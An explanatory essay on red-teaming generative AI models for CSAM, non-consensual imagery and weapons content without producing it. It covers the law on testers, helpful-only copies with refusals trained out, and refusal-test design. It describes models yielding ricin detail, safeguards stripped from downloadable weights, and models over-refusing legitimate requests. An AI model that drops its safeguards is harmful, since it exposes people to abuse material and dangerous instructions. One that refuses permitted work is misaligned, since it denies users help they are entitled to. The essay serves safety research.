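# Testing whether an AI model can produce prohibited content without producing it

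## Why the output of a safety test can itself cause harm

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images or video on request, test whether each model will produce prohibited content, meaning content that a law or the developer's own policy forbids it to produce. Examples include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that covers AI-generated material; instructions for building weapons; and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is intimate images of an identifiable adult made or shared without that adult's consent. Government institutes and academic groups run such tests too. When the tester plays the part of a hostile user, the test is called red teaming.

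In the ordinary test, the tester writes prompts that request prohibited content, sends them to the model and collects the outputs. A person, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or another language model then labels each output as violating or not. The share of attempts that yield prohibited content is the violation rate. Developers often publish the share of harmless responses instead. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% on single requests that clearly broke the company's usage policy, so about 1.2% of the responses fell short. The number of failures means little without the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies, points out in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very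 different result from 500 in 10 million.

Every violation the test detects is a piece of prohibited content that the test itself created. At a violation rate of 1.2%, a run of 10,000 requests would produce about 120 such pieces. The tester can simply store them if the policy forbids insults, but if the prompts request CSAM, the tester may have committed an offence 120 times. Careful prompts do not remove the risk entirely. The Tech Coalition warns that a test that never seeks illegal material can still produce some unexpectedly, and the company must then report it to the authorities.

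### Three reasons for limiting output

Creating or holding a model's output is a crime when that output is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that United States law makes it illegal to red team a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) adds that in several jurisdictions merely attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the tester's purpose and whether or not the model produces anything. National laws differ in what they cover and in whether they exempt testers. As a result, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the UK's AI Security Institute in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Reports of AI-generated CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited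 Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to Zewe's MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, though reports also rise when companies search harder.

Weapons instructions are dangerous to keep or circulate because they could reach someone who would use them. In simulations for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), language models produced actionable harmful content, including a narrative with technical detail on making the poison ricin. The researchers published only enough of it to show that the detail was there, and they offer the material on request to other researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. Test questions can also be sensitive. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biological evaluations, has published only two paired examples and keeps the full set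 under restricted access. The legal risk is less sharp than with CSAM, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

Finally, the output can harm the people who view it and the people it depicts. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) collect accounts of red-teamers with nightmares, intrusive thoughts, persistent guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They argue that the work differs from moderating a website because the tester has to play the abuser to obtain the material. It is still unclear how common such injuries are. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which moderators who review CSAM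 had PTSD-like symptoms at levels comparable to those of emergency responders, but describes psychological research on red-teamers themselves as limited.

Generating an abusive image harms the person depicted even if few people see it. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) argue that creating a new image revictimises that person. They describe someone who suspects, from a model's name and description on a hosting website, that its maker trained it to produce intimate images of them. The obvious way to check this is to generate images and compare them with a photograph of that person. If the suspicion is correct, the check creates new intimate images of the victim.

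A precaution against one of these harms may not prevent the others. Storing outputs on a locked server can keep a toxin recipe from circulating, but creating CSAM is illegal even if it never leaves the server. Grading images with software spares human reviewers from seeing them, but it does not protect a person whose likeness the model has reproduced.

### Capability, compliance and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can produce under some use or adaptation, whether or not it normally would. A model complies when it goes along with a request for prohibited content and refuses when it obeys the ban. A safeguard is any measure that stops prohibited content, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs or outputs, or filtering its training data.

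An experiment at OpenAI shows that a model can be capable of far more than it will do when asked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how gpt-oss, a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download, did on four biology tests before its release. On one of them, a set of long-form questions called Gryphon Free Response, the version meant for release scored 0.0, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to refusal. They then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it beat the human expert baseline on the same test.

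The zero and the above-expert score are both correct, but they measure different things. The released version's score shows what happens when an ordinary user puts these questions to the model as OpenAI ships it. The copy's score shows what a determined group could obtain after downloading the weights. Wallace and colleagues describe this group as having technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Someone who saw only the zero might conclude that the model contained no dangerous knowledge.

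However, the copy's score reflects more than the ability that refusals had hidden. Wallace and colleagues attribute its improvement across the biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability from the extra training, which included biological data and practice in web browsing. Even after this training, the copy fell short of the human expert baseline at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI judged that the model added little to what other downloadable models already offered, and released it.

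Work on biological risk keeps the two measurements separate for the same reason. In *BioTIER*, a collection of prompts for measuring refusal in biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests of whether a model responds from tests of what it knows and what it can do in research tasks, and from uplift studies, which measure whether people perform better with the model's help. Refusal can be a poor guide even to how dangerous a model's output is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that in SPIKE-Bench, which examined protein sequences written by language models, refusal behaviour poorly predicted the sequences' functional risk scores.

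Developers sometimes test a version of a model trained not to refuse, which they call "helpful-only". The reason is clear for a model with downloadable weights, because outsiders can do the same training and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers also do this with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3 model to approximate the most an adversary could extract from the released model by getting past its safeguards. Anthropic included a helpful-only version in its September 2026 evaluation of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run automated influence campaigns.

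Testing without safeguards can also reveal capability gains that the safeguards hide. In its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found the model somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests when both ran without safeguards, but comparable when both ran with them. A developer who tested only with safeguards on would have had no sign that they were now restraining a more capable model.

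A helpful-only copy of a model must itself be guarded, and OpenAI did not release the weights of its retrained gpt-oss. Such a copy cannot be used to test safely for CSAM, because a model that never refuses would respond to the test by creating the illegal image.

### The model, its adaptations and the product

A result also depends on whether the tester examined a base model, an adapted model or a deployed product. A base model here means the model as its developer trained it, before anyone else alters it. An adapted model is a base model that someone has trained further or combined with an add-on. The most common add-on for image models is the LoRA adaptor, a small file of weight changes that specialises an existing model for a subject or style. A deployed product adds safeguards around a model. OpenAI, for example, lists classifiers, user monitoring, human review of flagged cases and hash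 matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

A product's good test result may not hold for the model inside it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through its programming interface without a system prompt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a product gives its model, and the website's includes safety instructions. With a downloadable image model, the product's protections can disappear entirely because, as Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can easily remove filters on input and output.

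A base model that passes a safety test may still produce prohibited content once someone adapts it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, distinguish direct misuse, where a person only prompts the model, from adaptation, where the person first changes its weights. They removed most pictures of children from a model's training data and measured how many prompts it took to obtain an image of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for CSAM. The filtering made direct misuse harder, but at most 12 prompts were still enough with high probability. After further training on 1,000 pictures of children, the filtered model needed about as few prompts as a model trained without filtering. AISI therefore holds that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, even where the law lets testers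 generate the material.

Adaptations are hard to judge one at a time. Mai and colleagues observe that a person can combine individually harmless components into something that produces NCII, so an investigator who tests the parts separately may find nothing. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly note that an adaptor's capability depends on how people will use it, not on the file alone. They settled for the narrower question of whether someone had trained the adaptor directly on the prohibited material.

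### Testing with and without output

The ordinary test is a generative evaluation, which prompts a model and judges what it produces. This misses anything the tester did not think to request and, as Suriyakumar and colleagues argue, a different user with different prompts may obtain something else. A non-generative evaluation infers capability from a model's weights or internal activity and produces no output. Suriyakumar and colleagues' own method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into an adapted image model and reads its internal responses without ever completing a picture. The conclusion rests on inference, since nobody sees the model produce the prohibited content.

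A generative evaluation need not create prohibited content. Testers can ask the model for a lawful stand-in instead. If they choose it well, all the output is legal, but they must then justify drawing conclusions about prohibited content from the results. Testers can also combine methods, for instance by using a classifier to grade the outputs of a refusal test. The table lists the methods in the order that later sections discuss them.

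| Method | What it generates | Who can see it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Prohibited content whenever the model complies | Testers and graders | How often this version complies with these prompts |
| Repeated attempts | More of the same, in proportion to the attempts | Testers and graders | A limit on the violation rate for these prompts |
| Lawful stand-in | Permitted or less dangerous content | Testers, and often the public | Capability for the stand-in; for the real content, an inference |
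| Examination of internals | No output | Nobody | Signs that someone specialised the model for prohibited content |
| Grading by classifier | Whatever the prompts elicit, prohibited content included | Software, with people only for checks | A violation rate as accurate as the classifier |
| Authorised testing | Prohibited content, within legal permission | Approved staff of the authorised tester | Direct evidence of capability under the conditions tested |

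## What the law lets testers generate and keep

A tester who asks a model for prohibited content may perform several acts that criminal law treats separately. Sending the prompt may count as an attempt to create the content. If the model complies, the tester has created an image, possesses it while it is stored, and distributes it by passing it to a colleague or an outside grader. Testing an adapted model can add another act, because the tester must hold, and sometimes build, a model made to produce the material.

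Whether each of these acts is a crime depends on the country and on whether the image is CSAM or NCII. Mai and colleagues compare the United States with England and Wales, which form a single criminal jurisdiction within the UK. The table combines their comparison with the statutes and omits US state laws.

| Act | CSAM, US federal law | NCII, US federal law | CSAM, England and Wales | NCII, England and Wales |
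|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to create | Offence | No offence | Offence | Requesting an image is itself an offence |
| Creating | Offence | No offence | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence for most realistic images | No offence | Offence | No general offence |
| Sending to others | Offence | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| Holding a purpose-built model | No specific offence | No specific offence | Offence enacted, but not in force in August 2026 | Making or supplying is an offence; possession alone is not |
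| Exemption for testers | None | None | Ministers may create one | Ministers may create one |

### Synthetic images under US federal law

The federal position on synthetic CSAM depends on a 2002 Supreme Court decision, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The Court struck down parts of a 1996 statute that banned images that only appeared to show a child in sexual conduct. Earlier decisions had allowed bans on child pornography because making it harmed real children, but the Court reasoned that a wholly synthetic image records no crime against a child. Such an image is therefore protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child.

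Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers obscene synthetic images of children. To decide whether material is obscene under *Miller v. California* (1973), courts ask whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this is a judgement about context, which nobody can make from the image alone. A tester therefore cannot write a prompt or train a classifier that reliably keeps synthetic images of children lawful. Federal law also covers images of identifiable children and computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from a photograph of a real child. A photorealistic image generator could easily produce images in any of these categories.

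The law on possession is a little looser. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. The judge left the charge of producing the images in place, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling would do little to protect a developer, whose servers are not a home and who would have created the images as well as kept them.

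Federal statutes also offer a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. This may help a tester who obtains an illegal image by accident, but it applies only to possession charges, and a large test would soon exceed the limit. At the 1.2% violation rate in the earlier example, a tester should expect the third image after about 250 requests.

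Suriyakumar and colleagues claim that an attempt is unlawful whatever its purpose and whether or not it succeeds, which is mostly right for federal law. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code, which covers receiving, distributing and possessing CSAM, punishes an attempt as severely as the completed offence. Section 1466A, the PROTECT Act's obscenity provision, does the same for producing it. A model's refusal would not clear the person who sent the request, and neither section has an exception for research or safety testing.

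The purpose of a test may still matter, because an attempt in US law requires an intention to commit the offence. A developer who hopes that the model will refuse could argue that it never intended to obtain an image. I doubt many company lawyers would approve a test on that basis, since the developer deliberately requested the image and may have designed the prompt to defeat a refusal. The same question arises in England and Wales, where the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires both an intention to commit the offence and an act that is more than merely preparatory.

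The TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) but does not cover creating or possessing it. A developer can therefore test for NCII internally without breaking that Act. Some states have gone further, so the developer would also need to check each state's law.

Testers can struggle to tell whether they have produced NCII. Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how close a likeness must be before the person counts as identifiable. Even a request for a fictional adult might produce a real person's face. Mai and colleagues cite a study of six synthetic face recognition systems in which researchers could match generated faces to real faces in the training data every time, though human reviewers doubted some of the matches.

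### Reporting and keeping the output

Section 2258A of the federal code requires an online platform that finds CSAM among its test outputs to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve what it reported for a year. The law protects the platform from prosecution for reporting and preserving the material, but not for creating it, so a developer that reports its own test output may be reporting its own offence. A laboratory that runs no online service does not have this duty to report, but the offences of creating and possessing CSAM still apply to it.

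Even after testers delete every image, it may be unclear whether they can legally keep the model. Guidance from the US Department of Justice treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, takes a similar approach. The obvious example is a compressed file of pictures, but Mai and colleagues ask whether a model's weights could count too.

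For most models, the comparison between weights and a compressed file seems weak. A compressed file stores each picture exactly, while weights store a function learned from many pictures. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most-duplicated images in a training set. There is much less research on LoRA adaptors, which people can train on a few images and may therefore retain more of each one. It is unclear whether the law lets a tester keep an adaptor trained on CSAM for later study.

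### State laws and the Arkansas exemption

No federal offence specifically covers building or holding a model for producing CSAM. Some states have created one, with quite different consequences for testers:

- Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. A developer that builds a model for testing has another purpose, so it has a reasonable argument that the ban does not apply.
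- Tennessee makes it a crime knowingly to possess, distribute or produce tools designed for creating CSAM. A tester who downloads a suspected CSAM generator in order to examine it could fall within those words.
- Minnesota prohibits the owner of a website or other service from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, meaning remove the clothing from that person's image. The ban turns on what the service does and does not require any intent to cause abuse.

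Mai and colleagues list no exemption in the United States that lets approved organisations test whether a system can produce CSAM. Arkansas does exempt some testing from its own state law, but a state cannot excuse a breach of federal criminal law, so a tester there could still face federal prosecution. If the test used servers in another state, or the tester sent the results there, that state's law might apply as well.

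### Offences in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales has no equivalent of the *Ashcroft* exception. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI images, whether or not a real child appears in them. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons, drawings and other unrealistic images, though it sets a different threshold for what they must show. A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an indecent photograph but not to making one, which is what a generative evaluation does. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, therefore warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence even by creating criminal imagery inadvertently.

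Text can be illegal too. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, and Parliament has since extended this to guidance on making AI-generated images of such abuse. An evaluator who asks a language model for such instructions and stores a detailed answer may therefore commit an offence even if no image is generated.

The law on intimate images of adults long covered only sharing them. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image, or to request its creation, without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. A tester may therefore be at risk even if the model refuses, because the request is itself an offence.

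The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences that apply to the model itself. Once section 72 comes into force, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover a LoRA adaptor. Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years.

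The government does not intend these offences to catch ordinary developers. Its factsheet on the child sexual abuse measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the target as offenders who optimise models specifically to produce CSAM. On this account, a general-purpose model that someone misuses is not a CSA image-generator. But a tester who retrained a model for CSAM, in the way Wallace and colleagues did for worst-case testing in biology, would be adapting it to create the material, which is very close to the conduct the offence describes.

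The law provides defences for the intelligence agencies, for Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might argue that a safety test prevents crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged. The defence in section 72 also covers only the generator offence, so the developer would need a separate defence for every image the model produced.

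### Section 111, step by step

The UK government accepted in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law either blocked companies from testing for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography or exposed them to significant legal risk. Its remedy is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The section gives a Secretary of State (a senior government minister) the power to create a protection for testers later, but does not itself protect them.

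The minister must first write regulations that set out the defence, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them in draft. The minister can then authorise particular organisations or people to test. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, which the UK government regards as an essentially contractual or regulatory matter. The government chose not to require a vote because the list of testers may need to change quickly, and a delay could leave nobody able to examine a new kind of generator.

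Authorised testers might include technology firms and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Internet Watch Foundation expects to be one of them. The minister can also authorise officials in government departments.

An authorisation can cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which police would want to know about a seized adaptor. It can also cover investigating whether the technology could be used to create such material, which a developer would want to know about a new base model. The defence can extend to acts done "in connection with" a test. These presumably include storing the outputs and passing them to a grader, though the regulations will have to settle the details.

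Section 112 lists the offences for which the regulations can provide a defence. In England and Wales these include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a CSA image-generator, and possessing a manual on abuse. They also include sharing, creating or requesting intimate images of adults, and several offences concerning extreme or obscene pornography. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists.

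The list omits one offence that a tester could plausibly commit. It includes the CSA image-generator offence but not its counterpart for intimate images, which section 99 created. Someone who merely holds an intimate-image generator does not need the defence, because section 99 does not prohibit possession. But someone who adapts a model to find out how easily it can produce NCII might need it. For now, that tester would have to rely on section 99's own defences, such as having taken all reasonable steps to prevent the model's use on people who had not consented. The minister can add the offence by regulation. The UK government asked for this power partly in case new laws inadvertently failed to update the list.

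The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw it. They may also require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. The regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions, but the maximum penalty is a fine, compared with five years in prison for the CSA image-generator offence. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence to the underlying offence, which will matter much more to testers than the fine.

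Mai and colleagues say the defence is still being put into operation. Until ministers make the regulations and issue authorisations, section 111 does not protect testers in England and Wales. The later section on control of the test covers how authorised testers should store the material and limit access to it.

### The EU ban

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM. Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore examine an unreleased model in its own laboratory without breaching the Act, but an outside group testing a product already on the market cannot rely on this exclusion.

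The exclusion also does not change national criminal law on the images themselves. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish the production of CSAM "without right", generally including realistic images of children who do not exist. According to its preamble, the phrase "without right" allows states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. Member states may therefore exempt testers, but the directive does not itself create an exemption, so a laboratory would need to check its own country's law.

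### The argument over a US safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has argued that the United States should adopt a narrow safe harbour, which would protect developers from prosecution for testing their models for CSAM in good faith if they met set conditions. She repeated the argument in January 2026, after the Grok scandal had drawn attention to what image generators could do.

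Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available through his social network X. Its image generator, launched in 2025, had a "spicy mode" for adult content. Users generated thousands of images that "undressed" people without their consent, according to The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes*, and some of the images sexualised children. After the backlash, xAI introduced measures to stop users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue.

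The main argument for a safe harbour is that current law deters people who are trying to prevent abuse. Developers cannot be sure that a safeguard works if they are not allowed to test it against the content it is meant to stop. The UK government gave essentially this reason for section 111, adding that developers who cannot test also cannot check whether their fixes have worked.

I think the Grok case only partly supports this argument. Creating intimate images of adults was not a federal crime, so federal law did not stop xAI from testing whether Grok would undress them. xAI could have used photographs of consenting volunteers to avoid harming anyone. The law was a serious obstacle only to testing for images of children. A safe harbour would have let xAI test for those directly, but lawful tests could already have found much of what went wrong.

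The most serious objection is that an exemption allows people to create abuse images that would not otherwise exist. Keeping them on a secure server does not undo the harm to anyone they depict. Supporters can reply that a test creates a limited number of images under controlled conditions, while an unsafe product can create them without limit. Outside the laboratory, the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated CSAM videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies that it found 13 the year before. The supporters' reply is convincing when a test could lead a developer to fix a model before release, but much less so when everyone already knows that the model can produce CSAM, because another test would create more images and reveal little new.

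An exemption could also be abused. A person caught with CSAM might claim to have been testing a model, and a court would have to decide whether the claim was honest. Britain requires authorisation in advance, so someone without it cannot use the defence at all. This makes false claims easy to reject, but it also excludes an independent researcher whom no minister has approved. A good-faith rule could protect that researcher, but everyone would be unsure who qualifies until a prosecutor or judge decided. The British approach seems better to me for CSAM, because few organisations need to run these tests and they would probably value certainty more than flexibility.

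In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. That would help with many kinds of safety research, but it cannot substitute for legislation, because companies cannot exempt anyone from criminal law.

Another complaint is that a safe harbour leaves testing voluntary. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the British power but observes that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants the law to make developers assess before release whether their systems could be adapted to generate CSAM. A careless developer could ignore a safe harbour, and even a careful one might hesitate, since a test that finds CSAM brings duties to report it and pressure to delay the product. This seems to me a reason to add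 a requirement to the exemption rather than reject the exemption, since a government can hardly order companies to run tests while threatening to prosecute them for doing so.

### Weapons and terrorism material

The law is generally more permissive about weapons instructions, because many of the offences depend on what a person intends to do with them. US federal law, for example, prohibits teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A developer that generates these instructions in a closed test has no such intention, though secrecy and export laws may still restrict what it can share, particularly about nuclear weapons or with foreign colleagues. British terrorism law is stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence merely to record or possess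 information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research counts as a reasonable excuse, but the Act does not mention commercial safety testing, and the offences section 112 lists for authorised testers do not include any under terrorism law.

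## Testing whether a model refuses

A refusal test sends a model requests for prohibited content and measures how often it complies. The method works much better for text that a tester can lawfully request, such as most weapons instructions, than for CSAM, where the request itself may be an offence. The Tech Coalition suggests that child-safety testers may have to keep to content, behaviour and scenarios that they can test lawfully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, reports that the model gave no help to users who wanted to evade CSAM detection systems.

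### Building the test

A policy usually forbids broad things, such as help with weapons, so the tester first divides it into categories narrow enough to write requests for. Weapons might be split into explosives, firearms and biological agents. The tester also writes down what counts as a violation in each category. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas. OpenAI has a written specification for each category that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, according to its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

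The tester then writes requests at several levels of severity, because a model that refuses a blunt request for a bomb recipe may still answer a technical question that serves the same purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate biology scores for severe, dual-use and benign requests. A dual-use request has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a question about why a virus is growing poorly, which a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask. If the tester merged the levels, the violation rate would depend heavily on how many easy requests the set contained.

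Each prohibited request needs a similar permitted request for comparison. A request to undress a named woman in a photograph might be paired with a request to change the colour of her coat, and a question about how to groom a child might be paired with a parent's question about the signs of grooming. The closer the wording, the better the pair shows whether the model is responding to a harmful purpose or only to alarming words.

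Before running the requests, the tester records the model version, the system prompt, the language and which safeguards are on. Anthropic tests in seven languages without the real-time checks and monitoring that protect its products, and OpenAI also tests without its system-level safeguards. Their figures therefore describe the model's own behaviour and probably overstate how much harmful content would reach users. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Yuan and colleagues therefore collected four replies to every prompt for their comparison. A later section covers how many attempts a tester needs.

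A grader then gives each reply one of four labels:

- **Refusal:** the reply declines and gives none of the prohibited content.
- **Safe alternative:** the reply withholds the prohibited content but offers something permitted, such as safety advice or a general overview.
- **Partial help:** the reply gives some of the prohibited content.
- **Full help:** the reply gives everything the user requested.

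On a prohibited request, partial help and full help are both violations. The hardest replies to label are those between a safe alternative and partial help, because the two differ in how much detail they give and may have the same tone. Anthropic describes a case where Claude Opus 5 refused to help coordinate fake social media posts, and a grader who read only the first sentence would have recorded a refusal. But the model then explained its refusal in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect such campaigns.

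### Keeping a failure from becoming a full answer

A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to answer, so it rarely needs the whole answer. If a model has started listing the steps for making a nerve agent, letting it finish would add a lot of danger and show very little more about whether it refuses.

The simplest precaution is to cap the length of the reply, for example at 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This works well for long procedures, which usually open by restating the question. It fails when a single sentence can break the rule, for example by sexualising a child or giving a private person's home address. Models that reason before they answer can also include the prohibited detail in their reasoning. If the cap covers the reasoning too, it may end the run before the model has refused or complied.

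The tester can instead run software that reads the reply as it arrives and stops the model once the opening words show that it is complying, for example by introducing a list of steps. OpenAI uses a more careful version as a product safeguard. For higher-risk uses, the reply pauses partway through while a check examines suspect content, and it resumes only if the check does not confirm harm. A tester who used this design would keep only as much prohibited text as the check needed to recognise it.

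First-word scoring avoids generating a reply at all. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the tester can read those probabilities without letting the model continue. The tester lists some openings that signal refusal, such as "I can't help with", and some that signal compliance, such as "Here are the steps". The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. Adding up each list gives a score:

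score = log [ P(refusing openings) / P(complying openings) ]

A positive score means that the model is more likely to open with a listed refusal than with a listed agreement. If the refusing openings have a total probability of 0.60 and the complying ones 0.15, the ratio is 4 and the score, its natural logarithm, is about 1.4. The remaining 0.25 belongs to openings on neither list, which the score ignores. An opening's probability falls as it gets longer, so the openings on both lists should be of similar length. The tester also needs access to the probabilities. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute them, but companies that offer closed models often restrict or withhold them.

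All these shortcuts can fail because a reply's opening does not always predict the rest. A reply that calls the question interesting and then declines would inflate the violation rate, while one that begins with a warning and then answers in full would lower it. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar mismatch using multiple-choice questions. The answer favoured by a model's first-token probabilities differed from the answer it went on to write more than 60% of the time in the worst cases. The refusal rates did not match either, and the mismatch was especially bad for models with heavy conversational or safety training.

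That figure probably does not apply to requests for prohibited content, where refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, but it is still a good reason to check the shortcut before relying on it. A tester can check it safely by collecting full replies in a category where the output is merely rude, then counting how often the label from the opening matches the label from the whole reply.

A shortened test also cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that common ways of grading attacks on safeguards overstated the attacks' success, partly because they counted replies that were too vague or wrong to help anyone. Early stopping and first-word scoring can therefore support a claim that a model complies, but they provide little evidence of its capability because neither produces a full answer to check.

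### Image generators

Most image generators can't be stopped early in this way. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over a series of steps. It produces no equivalent of a text reply's opening words, which show agreement before the content appears. In the early steps the picture is too vague to judge, and by the time a classifier can recognise a prohibited image, most of it already exists. Some fast models need only a few steps, which leaves almost no time to intervene.

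The bare model also cannot decline in words. It turns every prompt into a picture, although its developer may have trained it to draw something harmless in place of prohibited content. In a product, refusals usually come from other components, such as a filter on prompts or a language model that passes requests to the generator. A tester can examine those components without creating images by disconnecting the generator. This shows which requests would have reached the generator, but not what the generator would have drawn or whether a filter on finished images would have caught it.

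### Reading violations and over-refusals together

Suppose that a tester sends 200 prohibited requests and their 200 permitted partners to two language models, with these invented results:

| Label | Model A, prohibited | Model A, permitted | Model B, prohibited | Model B, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 188 | 52 | 150 | 4 |
| Safe alternative | 8 | 18 | 40 | 6 |
| Partial help | 3 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
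| Full help | 1 | 110 | 3 | 170 |

Model A had 4 violations in 200 attempts, a rate of 2%, and Model B had 10, a rate of 5%. Model A did worse on over-refusal, which means refusing a permitted request. It refused 52 of the 200 permitted requests, or 26%, while Model B refused 4, or 2%. A developer could make either model look better by publishing only one of the two rates. A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

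The tester must also decide how to count replies that offer a safe alternative instead of answering a permitted request. If a user asks about the signs of grooming and the model gives only a helpline number, it has not answered the question, even though it has not explicitly refused. Counting such replies as over-refusals raises Model A's rate to 35% and Model B's to 5%. Either definition is reasonable, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

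Which model is better depends on how many permitted and prohibited requests it will receive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sensitive requests are prohibited. At the rates above, and counting only outright refusals, Model A would commit 2 violations and refuse 2,574 permitted requests, while Model B would commit 5 and refuse 198. Choosing Model A would prevent 3 violations but add 2,376 needless refusals, or 792 for each violation prevented. That might be justified if the violations were usable instructions for a biological weapon, but it would be unreasonable if they were insults.

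Real models show the same pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting attacks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate, so those scores alone could make its safety training look more precise than it is.

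### From fixed benchmarks to system cards

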